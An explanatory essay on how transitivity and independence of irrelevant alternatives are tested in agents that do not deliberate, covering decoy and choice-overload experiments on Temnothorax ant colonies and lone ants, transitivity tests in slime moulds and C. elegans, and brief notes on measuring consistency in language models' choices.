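# Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives in agents that do not deliberate, and what this means for modelling AI choice

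## What the axioms say and how to test them on an agent that cannot explain itself

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose among options and how they ought to choose. Its standard model assumes that an agent has a ranking of the options and takes the highest-ranked one available. Economists developed the model for people. Biologists have since applied it to foraging animals, and AI researchers apply it to language models and other software. Whether any of these agents has such a ranking is an open question.

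An ant colony looking for a home is a good first case. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* nest in small cavities such as hollow acorns, and when something destroys the nest, the whole colony has to move. Scouts inspect possible sites, and a scout that finds an acceptable one goes back to recruit nestmates. These recruit others in a positive feedback loop, and once the number of ants at a site passes a threshold, most of the colony moves in. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that colonies show consistent preferences among sites, although a given worker may know of only one of them. So the colony can choose a nest without any ant weighing the options. Does it have preferences in the decision theorist's sense?

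### Reading preferences off choices

Nobody can ask a colony for its reasons, but its choices can be used as evidence of its preferences. Economists call this method revealed preference, and it goes back to Paul Samuelson in the 1930s. If an agent takes A when it could have had B, it has revealed a preference for A over B, whatever went on inside it. The data consist of menus, which are the sets of options available at each choice, and what the agent took from each menu. The method does not require speech, a brain or even a single body, so it also applies to a colony.

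Whether the data fit a ranking depends on a few conditions, or axioms. Completeness means that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent, so that none are incomparable. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. With a finite set of options, an agent that satisfies both has a utility function: a number for each option such that the agent's preferences follow the order of the numbers. Without transitivity no such numbers exist. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give the example of a language model that judges military target A morally worse to hit than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The scores for wrongness would have to fall from A to B, fall again from B to C, and fall once more to get back to A. (An agent with a cycle like this may also be open to a money pump, a series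 of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had and less money.)

The other main axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), holds when the relative preference between two options does not depend on which other options are on the menu. For an agent that always makes the same choice from the same menu, this means that if it takes A from a large menu, it still takes A when other options are removed. Economists know this requirement as a form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. An agent with a fixed ranking meets it because the top option stays on top when lower ones are removed.

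Most real agents, including people, sometimes choose differently from the same menu. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes an experiment in which John Hey gave 53 people the same hundred pairs of gambles in each of five sessions. On average, people changed 11% of their choices between the first session and the second, and nobody made identical choices in both. Hey did not let them say that they were indifferent, so some of the changes may have been random choices between gambles they liked equally. An experimenter who makes ants choose has the same problem, and also cannot tell indifference from incomparability, because both can produce an even split. Completeness is therefore hard to test from choices alone. Transitivity and IIA are easier to test once restated for an agent whose choices vary.

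### The same axioms in percentages

Suppose a colony chooses many times among three kinds of nest, A, B and C. The percentages below are invented. The first three rows show its choices when only two kinds are on offer. Each of the last three rows shows a different possible result when all three are on offer.

| Menu | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 60 | 40 | |
| B and C | | 78 | 22 |
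| A and C | 84 | | 16 |
| A, B and C, where C draws from both | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| A, B and C, where C draws only from B | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| A, B and C, where C sends choices to A | 66 | 24 | 10 |

When an agent's choices vary, the usual form of transitivity is weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The colony in the table passes, with rates of 60%, 78% and 84% for these three pairs. It also passes the stricter test of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A's rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two.

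The corresponding form of IIA is the constant-ratio rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under this rule, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B must be the same on every menu that contains both. When A and B are the only options, the ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5. If adding C reduces the shares of both nests by the same proportion, to 54 and 36, the ratio stays at 1.5. It rises to 2 if adding C reduces only B's share, and to 2.75 if adding C also increases A's share.

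Regularity is a weaker condition. It requires only that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. The new option may take its share from any of the existing ones. Only the bottom row of the table violates regularity, because A's share rises from 60 to 66. In that row, nest C, which loses to both of the others, has worked as a decoy, an inferior option that an experimenter adds to see whether it shifts choice between the others.

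Shares can mislead when a new option takes some of the choices. In the row where C draws only from B, A has 60% before and after, so A's share alone doesn't reveal the change. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, therefore also used a relative measure, equivalent to the difference between the two original options' shares divided by their sum, which runs from −1 to +1. In the invented data, it is 0.20 on the menu of two. With C added, it stays at 0.20 if the constant-ratio rule holds, rises to 0.33 if C draws only from B, and reaches 0.47 if adding C shifts choices to A.

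### Which condition implies which

The constant-ratio rule is the strongest of these conditions, provided that every option has some positive chance of being the choice. Luce proved that an agent then behaves as if each option had a fixed positive value *v*, with

P(A from a menu) = *v*(A) ÷ (the sum of *v* over everything on the menu).

For the colony that obeys the rule, the values of A, B and C are 54, 36 and 10. The other properties follow from the rule, and the lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* give short proofs. A new option adds a positive number to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the probability of every old option falls, as regularity requires. If A beats B at least half the time, then *v*(A) is at least *v*(B), and likewise for B and C. Since *v*(A) ÷ (*v*(A) + *v*(C)) goes up with *v*(A) and down with *v*(C), A must beat C at least as often as A beats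 B, and at least as often as B beats C. This is strong stochastic transitivity, which implies the weak kind. The odds also multiply. A beats B at 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at 3.6 to 1, so A must beat C at 5.4 to 1, or 84% of the time. The choice probabilities for two of the pairs therefore determine those for the third pair and for the menu of three, which makes the rule easy to refute.

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) covers agents that never choose some options. It shows that if such an agent satisfies Luce's axiom, it behaves as if it first used a non-random preference to narrow the menu to its best options, and then picked among those by Luce's formula. This result connects the deterministic and probabilistic versions of IIA.

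Random utility models are a more permissive family. At each choice, the agent draws a ranking, or a set of utilities, and chooses the option that the draw puts first. McCausland and Marley (2014), in *Bayesian inference and model comparison for random choice structures*, define such a model by a probability for each possible ranking. The chance of choosing A from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that put A above everything else on that menu. Luce's rule is the special case in which the utilities are independent draws from distributions of a particular shape. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because a ranking that puts A on top of a large menu also puts A on top of any smaller menu that contains it. A is therefore at least as likely to be chosen from the smaller menu.

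No distribution over rankings can produce the bottom row of the table, so a failure of regularity is more serious than a failure of the constant-ratio rule. This holds only if the distribution is the same on every menu, which matters a good deal with animals. If an animal is hungrier on the days when it sees three options, its rankings may have shifted for reasons unrelated to the third option.

### The red bus and the blue bus

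Much of the literature on IIA goes back to an example that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960. A music lover chooses a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over one of the Debussy quartet more often than not. A shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under another conductor. The quartet may well become the most frequent choice, because the two Beethoven recordings split the choices that went to one before. With invented numbers, Beethoven's share might go from 60% for one recording to 30% for each of two, while the quartet stays at 40%.

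Transport economists use a similar example about a commuter, and *Random Utility Models 2* gives figures for it. The commuter takes the car half the time when the only alternative is a red bus, and the same is true for a blue bus. When both buses run, the car keeps 50% and each bus gets 25%. The ratio of car to red bus rises from 1 to 2, so the constant-ratio rule fails. If the commuter is also indifferent between the buses, the rule would give each option a third, so painting half the buses blue would cut car use from a half to a third. Regularity still holds, because adding the second bus doesn't make either existing option more likely to be chosen.

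A random utility model can represent this pattern. On half of all mornings the commuter ranks the car first, and on the other half the commuter ranks both buses above the car, with either bus equally likely to come first. The utilities of the two buses are therefore correlated, and Luce's formula leaves out this kind of correlation. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a process called elimination by aspects that would give a similar result. The commuter attends to one attribute and eliminates every option that lacks it. Attending to convenience eliminates both buses, while attending to the environment eliminates the car and leaves the buses to split the remaining probability.

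The example affects how we should interpret experiments with animals. *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies* (Edwards and Pratt, 2009) notes that standard models of foraging assume an animal values each option on its own, not by comparison with the other options available. Bateson and her colleagues take a change in relative preference as evidence against such absolute evaluation, but it is evidence only against the combination of absolute evaluation and Luce's formula. The commuter's relative preference also changes, even though the value of the car on any given morning does not depend on the number of buses. When an added option resembles one of the originals, a change in relative preference alone does not show that the agent compares options, and a breach of regularity is much better evidence.

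Rieskamp and colleagues use "IIA" for a weaker condition than the one in the proof above, so their claim that IIA and regularity have no logical connection does not contradict it. Their condition concerns only order. If A does at least as well against C as B does, then A must also do at least as well against D as B does. Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that this condition is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. It does not limit what happens when a menu grows from two options to three, so it does not imply regularity.

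### Two other conditions called independence

The independence axiom of expected utility theory applies to preferences over lotteries. It requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the remaining 70% chance gives the same outcome in both cases. The axiom applies even if every menu has only two options. An agent can violate it and still rank all lotteries in a consistent order, and so satisfy both transitivity and IIA.

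The economist Kenneth Arrow used the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition on voting rules, which combine many voters' rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow's condition is that the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B. Voters' opinions of a third candidate can change without any change to the menu, and the condition forbids this from affecting the group's ranking of A and B. Luce called his axiom a probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support him with a theorem. But the principle in their theorem is the weak axiom of revealed preference for a single chooser, which Arrow also wrote about, rather than his condition on voting rules.

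### How consistent parts can make an inconsistent whole

Voting matters for ant colonies in another way, because a majority's preferences can form a cycle even when no voter's do, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose Anna ranks A over B over C, Ben ranks B over C over A, and Carla ranks C over A over B. Anna and Carla put A above B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Anna and Ben put B above C, so B beats C. Ben and Carla put C above A, so C beats A. The group's preferences are therefore intransitive, although each voter's are transitive.

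The same result holds if the three rankings belong to one agent in three moods. If the agent is in each mood equally often, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 67% of the time. This is a random utility model, so regularity holds, but weak stochastic transitivity fails.

A mixture of rankings can produce such a cycle only up to a certain strength. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture of rankings the three percentages add up to at most 200. If they are equal, each can be at most about 67%. An agent that made each of these three choices 80% of the time would total 240, so no mixture of rankings could explain its behaviour. McCausland and Marley call this condition the triangle inequality. They also report that, for five options or fewer, choices from pairs fit some random utility model whenever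 they satisfy it.

Pooling the choices of many animals can produce a cycle that no individual animal shows, so it is better to test each animal separately. Similarly, a colony's consistency is distinct from that of its ants and has to be tested with experiments on colonies. Averaging can also hide inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues found language models whose choices looked transitive when averaged over many sets of questions, although most of the individual sets did not fit a stable ranking.

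### How much data a test needs

Three options give four menus of two or more, so an experimenter can test them all. Five options give 26 menus, and ten give 1,013. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (2024) points out that data sets seldom contain every menu, or even every pair. Which axioms a data set can refute therefore depends on which menus it includes. To save effort, experimenters often present one pair of options and then the same pair with a decoy added. This tests regularity and the constant-ratio rule for that pair, but testing transitivity requires at least three pairs.

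Chance is the bigger problem. In the row of the table where the share of A rises from 60 to 66, 100 choices on each menu would give the difference a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is more than the rise itself. An experimenter would need about a thousand choices on each menu for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level. McCausland and Marley complain that many studies treat observed frequencies as if they were the underlying probabilities and count the violations. The most famous report of intransitive preferences in people, which Tversky published in 1969, did not hold up when Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed it with better statistics in 1985. Small violations in small samples of ants' choices deserve the same suspicion.

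### What these tests have to do with rationality

Researchers in this field often call a violation "irrational". In 2006 Alex Kacelnik, a zoologist at Oxford, distinguished three senses of "rational". Philosophers and psychologists mostly mean that a belief or action was reached by sound reasoning. Economists mean that choices are consistent with one another. Biologists mean that behaviour maximises fitness, the animal's contribution to later generations. Transitivity, IIA and regularity belong to the economists' sense, so the tests above only check whether choices are consistent.

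Consistent choices can still be very bad ones. A colony that always moved into the dampest, most exposed crevice available would satisfy every axiom and still die out. Rieskamp and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can call a person's preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla rational or irrational without knowing her goals, which is why theorists judge consistency instead. An animal might also break an axiom without being any worse off. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, conclude from work by Kacelnik and two colleagues that the economic axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour.

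### What counts as choosing without deliberation

Deliberation means working through reasons for and against the options before choosing. By this definition, slime moulds, worms and ant colonies do not deliberate, though the case of ant colonies is less clear.

Part of the dispute is about how scouts assess sites. On an earlier account, a scout compares sites directly and also varies how long it hesitates according to a site's quality. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, argued from mathematical models and simulations that a much simpler rule would be enough: a scout recruits if the site is good enough and otherwise keeps looking. This does not prove that ants use the rule. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* accepts that single ants can compare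 options, but holds that their behaviour during a move can be explained without this ability. Timing offers one way to test whether scouts compare sites. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, point out that an agent that compares two options directly should take longer over the pair than over one option alone. However, even a scout that does compare sites may only be registering that one cavity is darker than another, which is much less than weighing reasons.

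It is harder to say whether the colony as a whole deliberates. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* attributes a weighted additive strategy to colonies, at least in some circumstances. This strategy scores a site on each attribute, weights the scores by importance, and adds them up. People find this difficult, and someone who did it with pencil and paper would certainly be deliberating. If deliberation is defined by the function performed, perhaps the colony is deliberating too, with the work spread over hundreds of ants. The definition above suggests that it isn't, because nothing in the colony represents a consideration as a reason for or against a site. This is a choice about how to use the word "deliberation", and a reader who prefers the functional definition can use it without changing the axioms.

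For a language model, the practical criterion for deliberation is whether it writes out reasoning before it answers. Wasson and colleagues took their data from the model's probabilities for the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its reply, before any such reasoning, and they cite evidence that models that elaborate first can reach different conclusions. The same model can therefore count as deliberating or not, depending on how the experimenter runs it. A good deal of computation precedes even the first token, and it is unsettled whether any of it counts as deliberation. Transitivity can be tested without settling this, because the test is only whether some ranking could have produced the choices.

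## Experiments on ant colonies and lone ants

Most of the evidence on colonies comes from laboratory experiments in which they move to a new nest. An experimenter can take the roof off a nest, offer replacements that differ in one or two features, and see which one the colony chooses. The same ants also choose nests when alone, so the experimenter can offer the same options to a colony and to a single worker.

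### How a colony moves house

*Temnothorax* colonies are small. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* gives an average of around 80 workers for the acorn ant *T. curvispinosus*. A scout checks a cavity's brightness, shape, size and entrance. At first it recruits by tandem running, in which one nestmate at a time follows it closely to the site. Scouts start recruiting sooner for a good site than for a poor one, so a good site fills faster.

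Once the number of ants at a site passes a quorum threshold, scouts stop leading nestmates there and start carrying them, along with the brood and the queen. A scout seems to judge the number by how often it bumps into nestmates inside. Carrying is quicker than leading, so the first site to reach the quorum usually gets the whole colony. A small difference in how soon scouts recruit can therefore end in a unanimous move, even though most of the ants never inspected a second site.

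### Two good nests and two decoys

Edwards and Pratt gave acorn ant colonies a choice between two nests, each better than the other in one respect. Nest A was dark inside but had a large entrance, which is harder to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright inside. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the 26 colonies split about equally between the two. A decoy could therefore shift choice in either direction.

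The decoys were inferior to one nest but not to the other. A forum thread, *Contradictory in studies about ants*, quotes the decoys' dimensions from the original paper's methods section.

| Nest | Light inside | Entrance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 lux | large, but under 9.5 mm |
| B | between 40 and 300 lux | 1.6 mm |
| Decoy inferior to A | 40 lux | 9.5 mm |
| Decoy inferior to B | 300 lux | 1.6 mm |

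The first decoy is as dark as A but has a worse entrance, so a colony has no reason to choose it over A. It is darker than B, so it is not worse than B in every respect. In people and several other animals, a decoy like this tends to raise the share of choices that go to the better option, here A. Edwards and Pratt tested for violations of regularity and the constant-ratio rule and found neither, as the decoys had no effect on the colonies' choices between A and B.

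With 26 colonies, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose that each colony chose once from each menu and that its choices were independent. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% level, a decoy would have had to raise A's share from 50% to about 85%. Comparing the two decoy menus with each other is more sensitive, because the decoys should push colonies in opposite directions, but each decoy would still have had to move A's share by about 19 percentage points. If each moved it by 10 points, the experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. The result is therefore good evidence against a large decoy effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

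The even split is also ambiguous, because each colony may have been nearly indifferent, or half may have firmly preferred A and half B. Decoys should most influence a nearly indifferent chooser, so the null result is stronger evidence against a decoy effect if the colonies were nearly indifferent. Testing each colony repeatedly on the same pair would show which explanation is right.

Two decoys are not enough to test a general utility function for nests, which would also have to predict choices from larger menus and among nests that differ in height, floor area and distance. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* cautiously reports that these colonies respect IIA "in some situations", whereas slime moulds have violated it.

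### The same choice for a single ant

A lone worker ant will move to a new nest if it has brood to look after. Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer (2010) describe a tension in *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies*: a colony's choice can emerge from many poorly informed ants, yet a single ant can also make the whole decision.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and intact colonies the same difficult choice between two nests, with and without an unattractive decoy. The isolated ants changed their preference between the two nests depending on their experience of the decoy, but the colonies did not.

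Lone *Temnothorax* ants did respond to decoys, which makes the earlier null result in colonies more convincing. Without that response, the simplest explanation for the null result would be that the decoys were too weak or that the ants could not perceive the difference. How much the contrast shows depends on the size of the two shifts, since an effect that reaches significance in one group and just misses it in the other would not show that the groups differ. Sasaki and Pratt describe the lone ants' violation as strong.

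A switch of this kind probably violates regularity as well as the constant-ratio rule. If 60% of ants choose A and 40% choose B before the decoy is added, and the decoy then attracts 10% of the ants, B needs more than 45% to overtake A. Adding an inferior option would then have raised B's share. B could overtake A without gaining share only if the decoy took more than a fifth of the choices, which is unlikely for an unattractive decoy.

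Sasaki and Pratt argue that an ant colony can suppress systematic errors as well as random ones, because it spreads the decision over many members. Most of its scouts know only one nest and have nothing to compare it with, so a decoy has little chance to distort their judgement. Averaging, a common explanation for the wisdom of crowds, cancels random errors, but if a decoy biases every ant towards B, the average ant is biased towards B as well.

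A second experiment, reported in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2012), tested for choice overload, in which decisions get worse as options multiply. Lone ants and colonies chose from either two nests, one good and one poor, or eight, four of each kind. Lone ants mostly picked the good nest when there were two, but their choices were closer to random when there were eight. Colonies did equally well in both cases.

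This is also a test of IIA. Under Luce's formula, quadrupling both kinds of nest multiplies the total value of each kind by four, so the good nests together should keep the share that the single good nest had. The colonies' choices fit this prediction, but the lone ants' choices did not. The red bus/blue bus problem cannot explain the lone ants' result, because duplicates that split the choices for their own kind would leave the balance between good and poor nests unchanged. Regularity probably held, since each of the eight nests had a smaller chance of being chosen than before.

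### Do the options compete directly or run a race?

If colonies resist decoys because they do not compare nests, their decision times should differ from those of lone ants. In 2018 Sasaki and colleagues tested this with two models from research on vertebrates. In the tug-of-war model, an animal weighs the evidence for one option against the evidence for the other and decides when the difference is big enough, so a second option slows it down. In the sequential choice model, evidence for each option builds up separately and the animal chooses the first option to reach a threshold, so a second option shortens the average decision time.

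An invented example shows why. Suppose a colony takes either 60 or 120 minutes to accept a good nest when it is the only one available, and either 90 or 150 minutes to accept a poor one, with equal chances. The averages are 90 minutes for the good nest and 120 for the poor. When both are available and the two processes run independently, the colony chooses the poor nest only if accepting it would take 90 minutes and accepting the good one would take 120, which happens a quarter of the time. The average time to choose the poor nest therefore falls from 120 minutes to 90, while the average for the good nest falls only from 90 to 80. The poor nest's average falls more because the colony chooses that nest only when it would accept it quickly.

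The experimenters used 90 colonies of *T. rugatulus* and 92 workers from another 29 colonies. The good nest had a 2 mm entrance and the poor nest a 5.5 mm entrance. They tested each colony or worker once, offering it the good nest, the poor nest or both. Each lone worker had three items of brood to move. They timed each move from the removal of the old nest's roof until the last item of brood reached the new nest.

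| Comparison | Lone ants | Colonies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two nests against one, all choices | slower (p = 0.04) | faster (p = 0.04) |
| Poor nest chosen from two, against poor nest alone | no clear difference (p = 0.54) | faster (p = 0.01) |
| Good nest chosen from two, against good nest alone | slower (p < 0.01) | no clear difference (p = 0.71) |

The tug-of-war model fits lone ants better, and the horse-race model fits colonies better, though two of the p values are only just below 0.05. The evidence for the horse race's most distinctive prediction, a large speed-up for the poor nest, comes from only the seven or eight colonies (about 18%) that chose that nest from the pair. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that neither model describes the data perfectly.

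The lone ants' delay also needs careful interpretation, because the measured time includes walking between the nests and carrying brood. In the simplest account, a lone ant accepts or rejects whichever nest it is in, keeps no memory of it, and moves on after a rejection. Sasaki and colleagues calculate that, for a wide range of nests, such an ant should settle after fewer visits when two nests are available. The real ants took longer, which counts against the threshold rule that Robinson and colleagues proposed, at least as a description of isolated workers, and suggests that the ants remember sites and compare them.

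*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes an experiment in which colonies chose accurately even though no ant could visit both nests and compare them. This kind of race between options would also explain why colonies resist decoys, since adding a slow option cannot help any of the others win.

The comparison is a little unfair to the single ant, because a worker rarely has to choose a home by itself and natural selection has shaped its behaviour for work within a colony. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the ability to compare sites may be useful when a colony has split between two nests and needs to reunite. Lone ants do show the decoy effect, but it may seldom harm a colony.

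Researchers have also tested rationality by measuring how long decisions take. If two nests are nearly the same, choosing the worse one does little harm, so an agent with limited time should decide quickly. People often take longer over such close calls. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) reports that lone rock ants, *T. albipennis*, also took longer when two nests were similar than when they were less similar, while whole colonies were faster when the nests were similar. "Rational" here means a sensible use of time, which neither transitivity nor IIA requires. A colony need not work out what is at stake to decide faster. If both nests in the similar pair are good, the colony has two options it could settle on quickly instead of one, so it tends to decide sooner.

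### When a single ant does better

Colonies do not always choose better than isolated ants. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (2013), Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues varied how much two nests differed in quality. Colonies chose the better nest more often than isolated ants when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices* explains that colonies put less effort into comparing the nests, which sometimes leads them to choose the worse one.

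The researchers attribute both results to positive feedback, which amplifies a slight advantage that a lone ant would miss. But it also amplifies chance events, such as several scouts finding the worse nest first. Once enough ants are recruiting to that nest, the colony can commit to it.

A colony that sometimes picks the worse nest from an easy pair can still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the constant-ratio rule. So colonies can be less accurate than lone ants on these tasks but more consistent when the set of options changes.

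Experience may change a colony's preferences, which is a more awkward problem for assigning it a fixed utility function. Lab Online's *Ants can change their priorities while househunting* describes a test in which colonies chose between a nest with a small entrance and a darker nest, before and after a treatment in which only one of these attributes was useful for telling nests apart. Among the 26 colonies for which the entrance was useful, the number choosing the small entrance rose from 10 to 17. Among the 28 colonies for which light was useful, the number choosing the darker nest rose from 16 to 19. The second increase is small, but both changes are in the direction expected if the colonies had learned which attribute was useful.

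The thread *Contradictory in studies about ants* reproduces the abstract of a study of rock ants in which familiarity with a site also affected the colony's choice. Some workers had visited a good empty nest before the colony needed it. They remembered where it was, reached it faster than by random search and did more than their share of the recruiting. The colony then tended to choose that nest over a new one.

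Another experiment on the same species found the reverse for poor nests. Colonies had a week to explore a poor nest while their home was still sound. When they had to move, they preferred an identical poor nest they had never seen. With good nests, these colonies showed no preference between familiar and unfamiliar ones, which is hard to reconcile with the first study. The avoidance of the familiar poor nest disappeared when the experimenters removed the ants' chemical marks or turned the landmarks around, so it depended on what the ants had learned about the place.

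None of this violates IIA as long as the description of an option includes the colony's history with it, so that "a poor nest that scouts rejected last week" and "a poor nest" count as different options. But the more history an option includes, the less useful a utility function fitted to last month's choices will be for predicting the next move. A colony's history also complicates decoy experiments. If every colony meets the decoy menu second, a change in preference may come from the decoy or from what the colony learned on its first move. A contributor to the same thread suggests repeating the decoy experiment with colonies that have already explored the sites, to test whether they still resist decoys when more of their ants know the alternatives.

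### Are colonies' preferences transitive?

The decoy experiments test IIA but not transitivity, which can only be tested with at least three linked pairs of options. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* discusses intransitive choices in social insects, but its examples are individual wasps and honeybees. If colonies add up weighted scores for each site, as the paper suggests they sometimes do, their preferences must be transitive, because each site has a single total. This follows from a theory of how colonies choose and still needs to be tested.

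In the acorn ant study of January 2026, ten colonies were each offered six pairs of nests that varied in brightness, height and entrance width. The pairs came in random order, four to seven days apart. Earlier work had suggested that these ants prefer dark nests, tall cavities and narrow entrances, in that order of importance.

| First nest | Second nest | Choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dark, short, narrow | dark, short, wide | no clear preference for the narrow entrance |
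| dark, tall, wide | dark, short, wide | more often the second |
| dark, tall, wide | bright, short, wide | almost always the first |
| bright, tall, wide | bright, short, narrow | the second in every completed move |
| dark, short, wide | bright, tall, narrow | almost always the first |
| dark, short, narrow | bright, tall, wide | almost always the first |

When one nest was dark and the other bright, the colonies nearly always chose the dark one, even if it was worse in both other respects. The authors suggest that this is because ants can enlarge a cavity or narrow an entrance after they move in, but cannot make a thin wall opaque.

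Colonies tended to choose the short cavity, contrary to the expected preference for height. Their preferences may still be stable, because the nests differed in more than height. To keep the volume constant, the experimenters made the short cavity twice as long as the tall one, which doubled its floor area. The tall nests also had a larger opening for the same entrance width. The colonies may have been choosing the larger floor or the smaller opening. In that case, an experimenter who labelled the nests by height alone would wrongly record a reversal of preference.

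The study also bears on completeness. When both nests were bright and one was short with a narrow entrance, only half the colonies moved. The others may have found neither nest good enough, been unable to choose between them, or just been inactive. The proportion that moved did not differ significantly across the six pairs, so this pair needs no special explanation. Decision time did not differ significantly either, but the test was weak with only ten small colonies, and the effect of the number of differing attributes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

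However, the design could not have revealed a violation of transitivity. The six pairs connect seven kinds of nest without forming a closed loop, so some ranking of the nests would have fitted any set of choices. A choice between the dark, short, narrow nest and the dark, tall, wide one would have closed a loop, because the first two rows link both to the dark, short, wide nest. The experimenters did not offer that choice in the dark, but they did offer the same contrast in bright nests, where all five colonies that moved chose the short, narrow one.

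## Experiments on slime moulds and nematode worms

The ant experiments did not test transitivity, but biologists have tested it in two simpler organisms. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons, and the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302.

### How a single cell picks a meal

In its feeding stage, *Physarum* is one cell with many nuclei, visible to the naked eye. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes it as a network of contractile tubes that pump the cell's fluid contents back and forth. The cell chooses by moving its own body. It first spreads outwards. When part of it finds food, more fluid flows that way and the tubes leading there widen, while the cell withdraws from regions where it found nothing. Its slime also marks places it has already explored.

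*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a 2023 review, reports that *Physarum* consistently takes the better of two options that differ in one respect, such as food concentration, temperature or light. Simple movement towards or away from a stimulus could explain most of these choices. But in *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) concluded that the cell can also compare options and combine information from repeated samples. They gave it a two-armed bandit problem, in which it had to sample two sources to find out which was better.

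*Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) describes how a slime mould cell can feed on several foods at once. The cell need not choose between them, so an experimenter needs a rule for what counts as its choice.

### Richer food in the light

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, asked whether having a brain causes the inconsistent choices that biologists had found in animals. They made slime moulds trade off food against exposure to light, which they avoid. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the design. The food was oatmeal at three concentrations, each placed in the light or the dark, making six options. The experimenters cut fragments from fed or starved slime moulds, and each fragment became a new individual that chose between two options in a dish.

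Fed slime moulds chose the richest food in the dark most often and the weakest food in the light least often. Starved slime moulds had similar preferences but were more likely to enter the light for the richest food. The choices between pairs fitted a ranking, so they were transitive.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because in 12 of the 15 possible pairs one option is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one. Only three pairs force a trade-off: the richest food in the light against the medium food in the dark, the richest in the light against the weakest in the dark, and the medium in the light against the weakest in the dark. If a slime mould always takes the plainly better option when there is one, its choices in these three pairs can go eight ways, and five of the eight fit a ranking. A slime mould that chose at random in these pairs, with equal odds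 for each option, would therefore make transitive choices five times in eight.

Slime moulds violated IIA in a food-choice experiment. According to Discover magazine, they showed no preference between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in the light. When the experimenters added 1% oatmeal in the dark, about 80% chose the 3% food and 20% chose the 5% food. The ratio between the two original options rose from 1 to 4, which breaks the constant-ratio rule, and the share of the 3% food rose from about half to 80%, which breaks regularity. Scientific American reports the shift in starved slime moulds and says they already preferred the food that gained, but in both accounts adding a poor option raised the share of a better one.

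A shift from 50% to 80% is large enough that about 40 trials on each menu would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

Edwards and Pratt offered ant colonies decoys that were inferior to only one of the original options, and detected no effect. The 1% oatmeal is the same kind of decoy, because it is as dark as the 3% food but poorer, and it is darker than the 5% food. Since it did affect the slime mould's choices, a decoy effect evidently does not require a brain. It may not require the cell to compare values either, and *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* proposes positive feedback as the explanation.

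### A cycle among three smells

*C. elegans* eats bacteria and finds them largely by smell and taste. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with drops of one attractant on two opposite sides and drops of a second on the other two. The drops also contained sodium azide, which paralysed worms on arrival, so each worm chose only once. After at least an hour, the experimenters counted the worms in each quarter of the dish.

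Researchers tested nematode worms on every pair of 28 options, made up of 27 doses of seven attractants and one blank. The 378 pairs took 5,670 dishes over 58 days. To measure how attractive each option was on its own, the researchers used its test against the blank. In more than 85% of cases, worms preferred the option that had done better in that test, so a single scale of attractiveness predicts most of their choices.

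The 28 options form 3,276 sets of three. The data were good enough to classify 351 of them with confidence, and 243 of those consisted of three different substances. About 3% of the 243 were fully intransitive, meaning the preferences formed a cycle. Violations of any form of transitivity, including the stricter forms of stochastic transitivity, were more common among sets of smells than among sets that mixed smells with salts. Iwanir and colleagues warn that the percentages depend heavily on which substances an experimenter includes.

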